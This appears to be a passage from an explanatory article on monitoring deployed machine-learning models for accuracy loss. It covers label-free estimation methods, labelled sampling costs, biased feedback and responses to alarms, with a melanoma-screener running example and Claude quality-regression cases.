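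Estimates for rare classes are much worse. Networks tend to be underconfident about classes with few training examples and overconfident about common ones, so a single correction suits mainly the common classes. When Li and colleagues tested a ten-class network on images from only its two rarest classes, the estimated accuracy was off by 27.0 points on average, or 21.7 with a separate correction for each class. Across the classification tasks, even MOVAL's estimates were off by 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision. If a new camera cut the melanoma screener's sensitivity from 90% to 70%, the 20-point drop would not be much larger than MOVAL's typical error for sensitivity.

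Li and colleagues advise using MOVAL when the scanner or site has changed but the patients and the definition of the disease have not. They recommend human review or new labels if the estimate drops below the acceptance threshold, if the confidence scores disagree strongly, or if the prevalence seems to have changed.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Suppose two clinics have the same photographs, and the system gives the same answers with the same confidence scores at both. At the first clinic, 95% of the answers are right. The second follows revised diagnostic criteria, under which only 90% are right. A method that estimates accuracy from only inputs and outputs gives both clinics the same estimate. If it reports 95%, it is wrong by five percentage points at the second clinic, and if it reports 92.5%, it is wrong by 2.5 points at both. In general, when two cases have the same inputs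 and outputs, the estimate for at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference between their true accuracies.

More unlabelled photographs would not help, because the clinics differ only in the correct answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves more generally that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption about how the data have changed. Such estimates are still useful when there is good reason to believe the assumption.

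Leest and colleagues look for that reason in the records of the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs. A fault there can look exactly like a change in the population, as when a music service's database wrongly records active listeners as inactive. Their method, counterfactual model testing, recreates both kinds of change on old labelled cases:

1. Check the pipeline's records for faults, such as a failed link between two tables or an out-of-date copy of the data.
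2. Damage the old inputs in the same way, but keep their labels. If a fault has erased the ages of 60% of new customers, erase them for 60% of old ones and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only data that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on these cases and grade it.

Engineers find out how much a repair would help by rerunning the test without that one fault. Similarly, if a new image server started compressing photographs too heavily, the melanoma clinics could compress the old labelled photographs by the same amount and count how many melanomas the screener still found.

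Leest and colleagues tested the methods by adding faults to real datasets. When data were missing from the music service's records, estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 13.5 points when they assumed no change, 4.9 with reweighting alone and 3.0 with the combined method. On 12 other datasets, the errors were 3.4, 2.6 and 1.7 points respectively. However, assuming no change was slightly better than the combined method for estimating F1 on loan defaults with missing data.

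The tests also helped to rank repairs. In a simulated 12-week deployment, a failed link affected many customers in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a table of payment types would have helped most. In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply as the share of customers who left nearly doubled, and the method did not detect the drop. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so engineers who relied on the estimate would not have known about it for over a month. The researchers also specified each fault for the method in their main experiments, whereas engineers have to find faults themselves.

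### The price of a labelled sample

Experts can label a random sample of cases to estimate accuracy without assuming anything about what changed, but estimates from small samples are noisy. If a system's accuracy is 95%, the standard error of the estimate from a weekly sample of n cases is √(0.95 × 0.05 / n). The table shows what happens if accuracy falls to 90% and the clinics raise an alarm whenever a week's estimate is more than two standard errors below 95%.

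| | 50 cases a week | 200 cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Size of the fall in standard errors | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Chance of an alarm in any one week | 38% | 79% |
| False alarms a year if nothing changes | about 2 | about 1 |
| Labels a year | 2,600 | 10,400 |

One week's sample of 50 cases will probably be too small to show the fall in accuracy, even though the system now makes twice as many errors. Pooling four weeks of samples gives the same precision as a single week's sample of 200, but the result comes a month late.

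Measuring sensitivity requires far more labelling when a disease is rare. A weekly sample of 200 people from the melanoma clinics would contain only about two melanomas. If the clinics instead re-examined 200 people a week whom the screener had cleared, in 20 weeks they would find about four missed melanomas if the screener's sensitivity was 90%, and about 13 if it was 70%. It would take months and thousands of examinations to be reasonably sure which sensitivity was correct.

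The clinics could use fewer labels by re-examining half of the people with borderline scores and one in 50 of the others. Each missed melanoma found in the first group would count as two, and each one found in the second as 50. This is efficient if most misses have borderline scores, but finding a single miss with a low score would change the estimate considerably.

Another way to save labels is to let a second model label many cases and use expert labels to correct it:

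error rate = error rate by machine labels on many cases + (true error rate − error rate by machine labels) on a few

Suppose the machine labels give an error rate of 4% on 3,000 photographs. On 200 photographs that dermatologists have also labelled, the true rate is 9%, but the machine labels give 5%. The corrected estimate is 4% + (9% − 5%), or 8%. This correction removes the machine's bias even when its labels are poor, but better labels make the estimate more precise.

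Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built a monitor on this idea. Unlike repeated weekly tests, it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often people check it. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to a classifier's input images, and the monitor used one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. The classifier's error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The monitor using both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 760, and one using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without true labels never raised an alarm.

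The saving was modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The delay is long partly because the monitor tracks the average error since the start, so a recent drop in accuracy takes a while to show up after a good early record.

### When only flagged cases get an answer

Ordinary feedback is easier to collect than a random sample, but it can be badly biased. Suppose the melanoma clinics biopsy everyone the screener flags and nobody else. When the new camera lowers sensitivity from 90% to 70%, they find 70 melanomas among 565 alarms instead of 90 among 585. The staff might think fewer patients had melanoma that year, because their records don't show that missed melanomas have risen from 10 to 30.

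Retraining on such records can make the problem worse. If the developers count every patient the system didn't flag as healthy, the 30 missed melanomas enter the training data as harmless moles. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if the hospital treats the patient in time to prevent the predicted emergency.

Statistical corrections can help only if doctors examine at least some cases of every kind. If they biopsy one in ten moles of a certain type, each result can stand for ten moles. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines a correction for selective labels with one for a changed mix of inputs. On hospital records, its estimates followed the true error more closely than those from methods that corrected only one of the two. The combined correction relies on the recorded data to explain which cases got labels, so it can fail if doctors act on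 something they do not write down.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals lose their usual comparison between readers when radiologists stop reading the X-rays that AI classifies as normal. It suggests an audit in which radiologists read a random selection of those X-rays.

Complaints are another biased sample. In August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and later traced them to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic said its own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers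 could inspect.

Users complained again in spring 2026, this time about the programming tool Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three product changes, which affected different users at different times, so the symptoms varied widely. The underlying model had not changed. A company that tests only the model can therefore miss a decline in the product people use.

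### Responding to an alarm

An alarm may be due to chance, a broken pipeline, a recent update or a real change in the world, and each calls for a different response. Labelling another sample can rule out chance, while the pipeline's records and a list of recent changes help find the cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, and suspending the system if safety is at risk.

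Raising the confidence threshold for answering is quick. If the system that names skin conditions answers only when its confidence is at least 97%, it answers 500 of the 1,000 new photographs, compared with 800 of the old ones. About 2% of these answers will be wrong, as before, if the confidence scores are still calibrated. Raising the threshold does not help if the confident answers have become wrong.

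Returning to an older version works when an update caused the decline. One change to Claude Code, an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, measurably reduced coding quality, and Anthropic reversed it after four days, according to LeadDev. An older version of the melanoma screener would not help with a new camera, because neither version was trained on images from it. Going back also requires a stored copy of the old version and its settings, and inputs in a format it can still read.

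Retraining can adapt a system to new conditions, but it takes time and needs newly labeled data that represent those conditions. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the exact cause of a performance problem before retraining. If a pipeline fault goes unnoticed, developers may train the new version on faulty data, and its performance may drop when someone repairs the fault.

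Each of these responses changes the system, so the earlier accuracy figure may no longer apply. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* calls for reassessing the performance claim after retraining, a new threshold or a change in how inputs reach the model. *PRIME 2.0* asks developers to repeat all the tests they ran before release. For the melanoma screener, that means testing on images from clinic cameras as well as phones, even if the update was meant to help only phone users. It also means adding new cases if the developers used the old test set to choose the update.

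Even an obvious fix to a model needs testing. In the last week of Leest and colleagues' simulated deployment, replacing out-of-date listening data with current data would have lowered the model's F1, because recall would have fallen more than precision rose.
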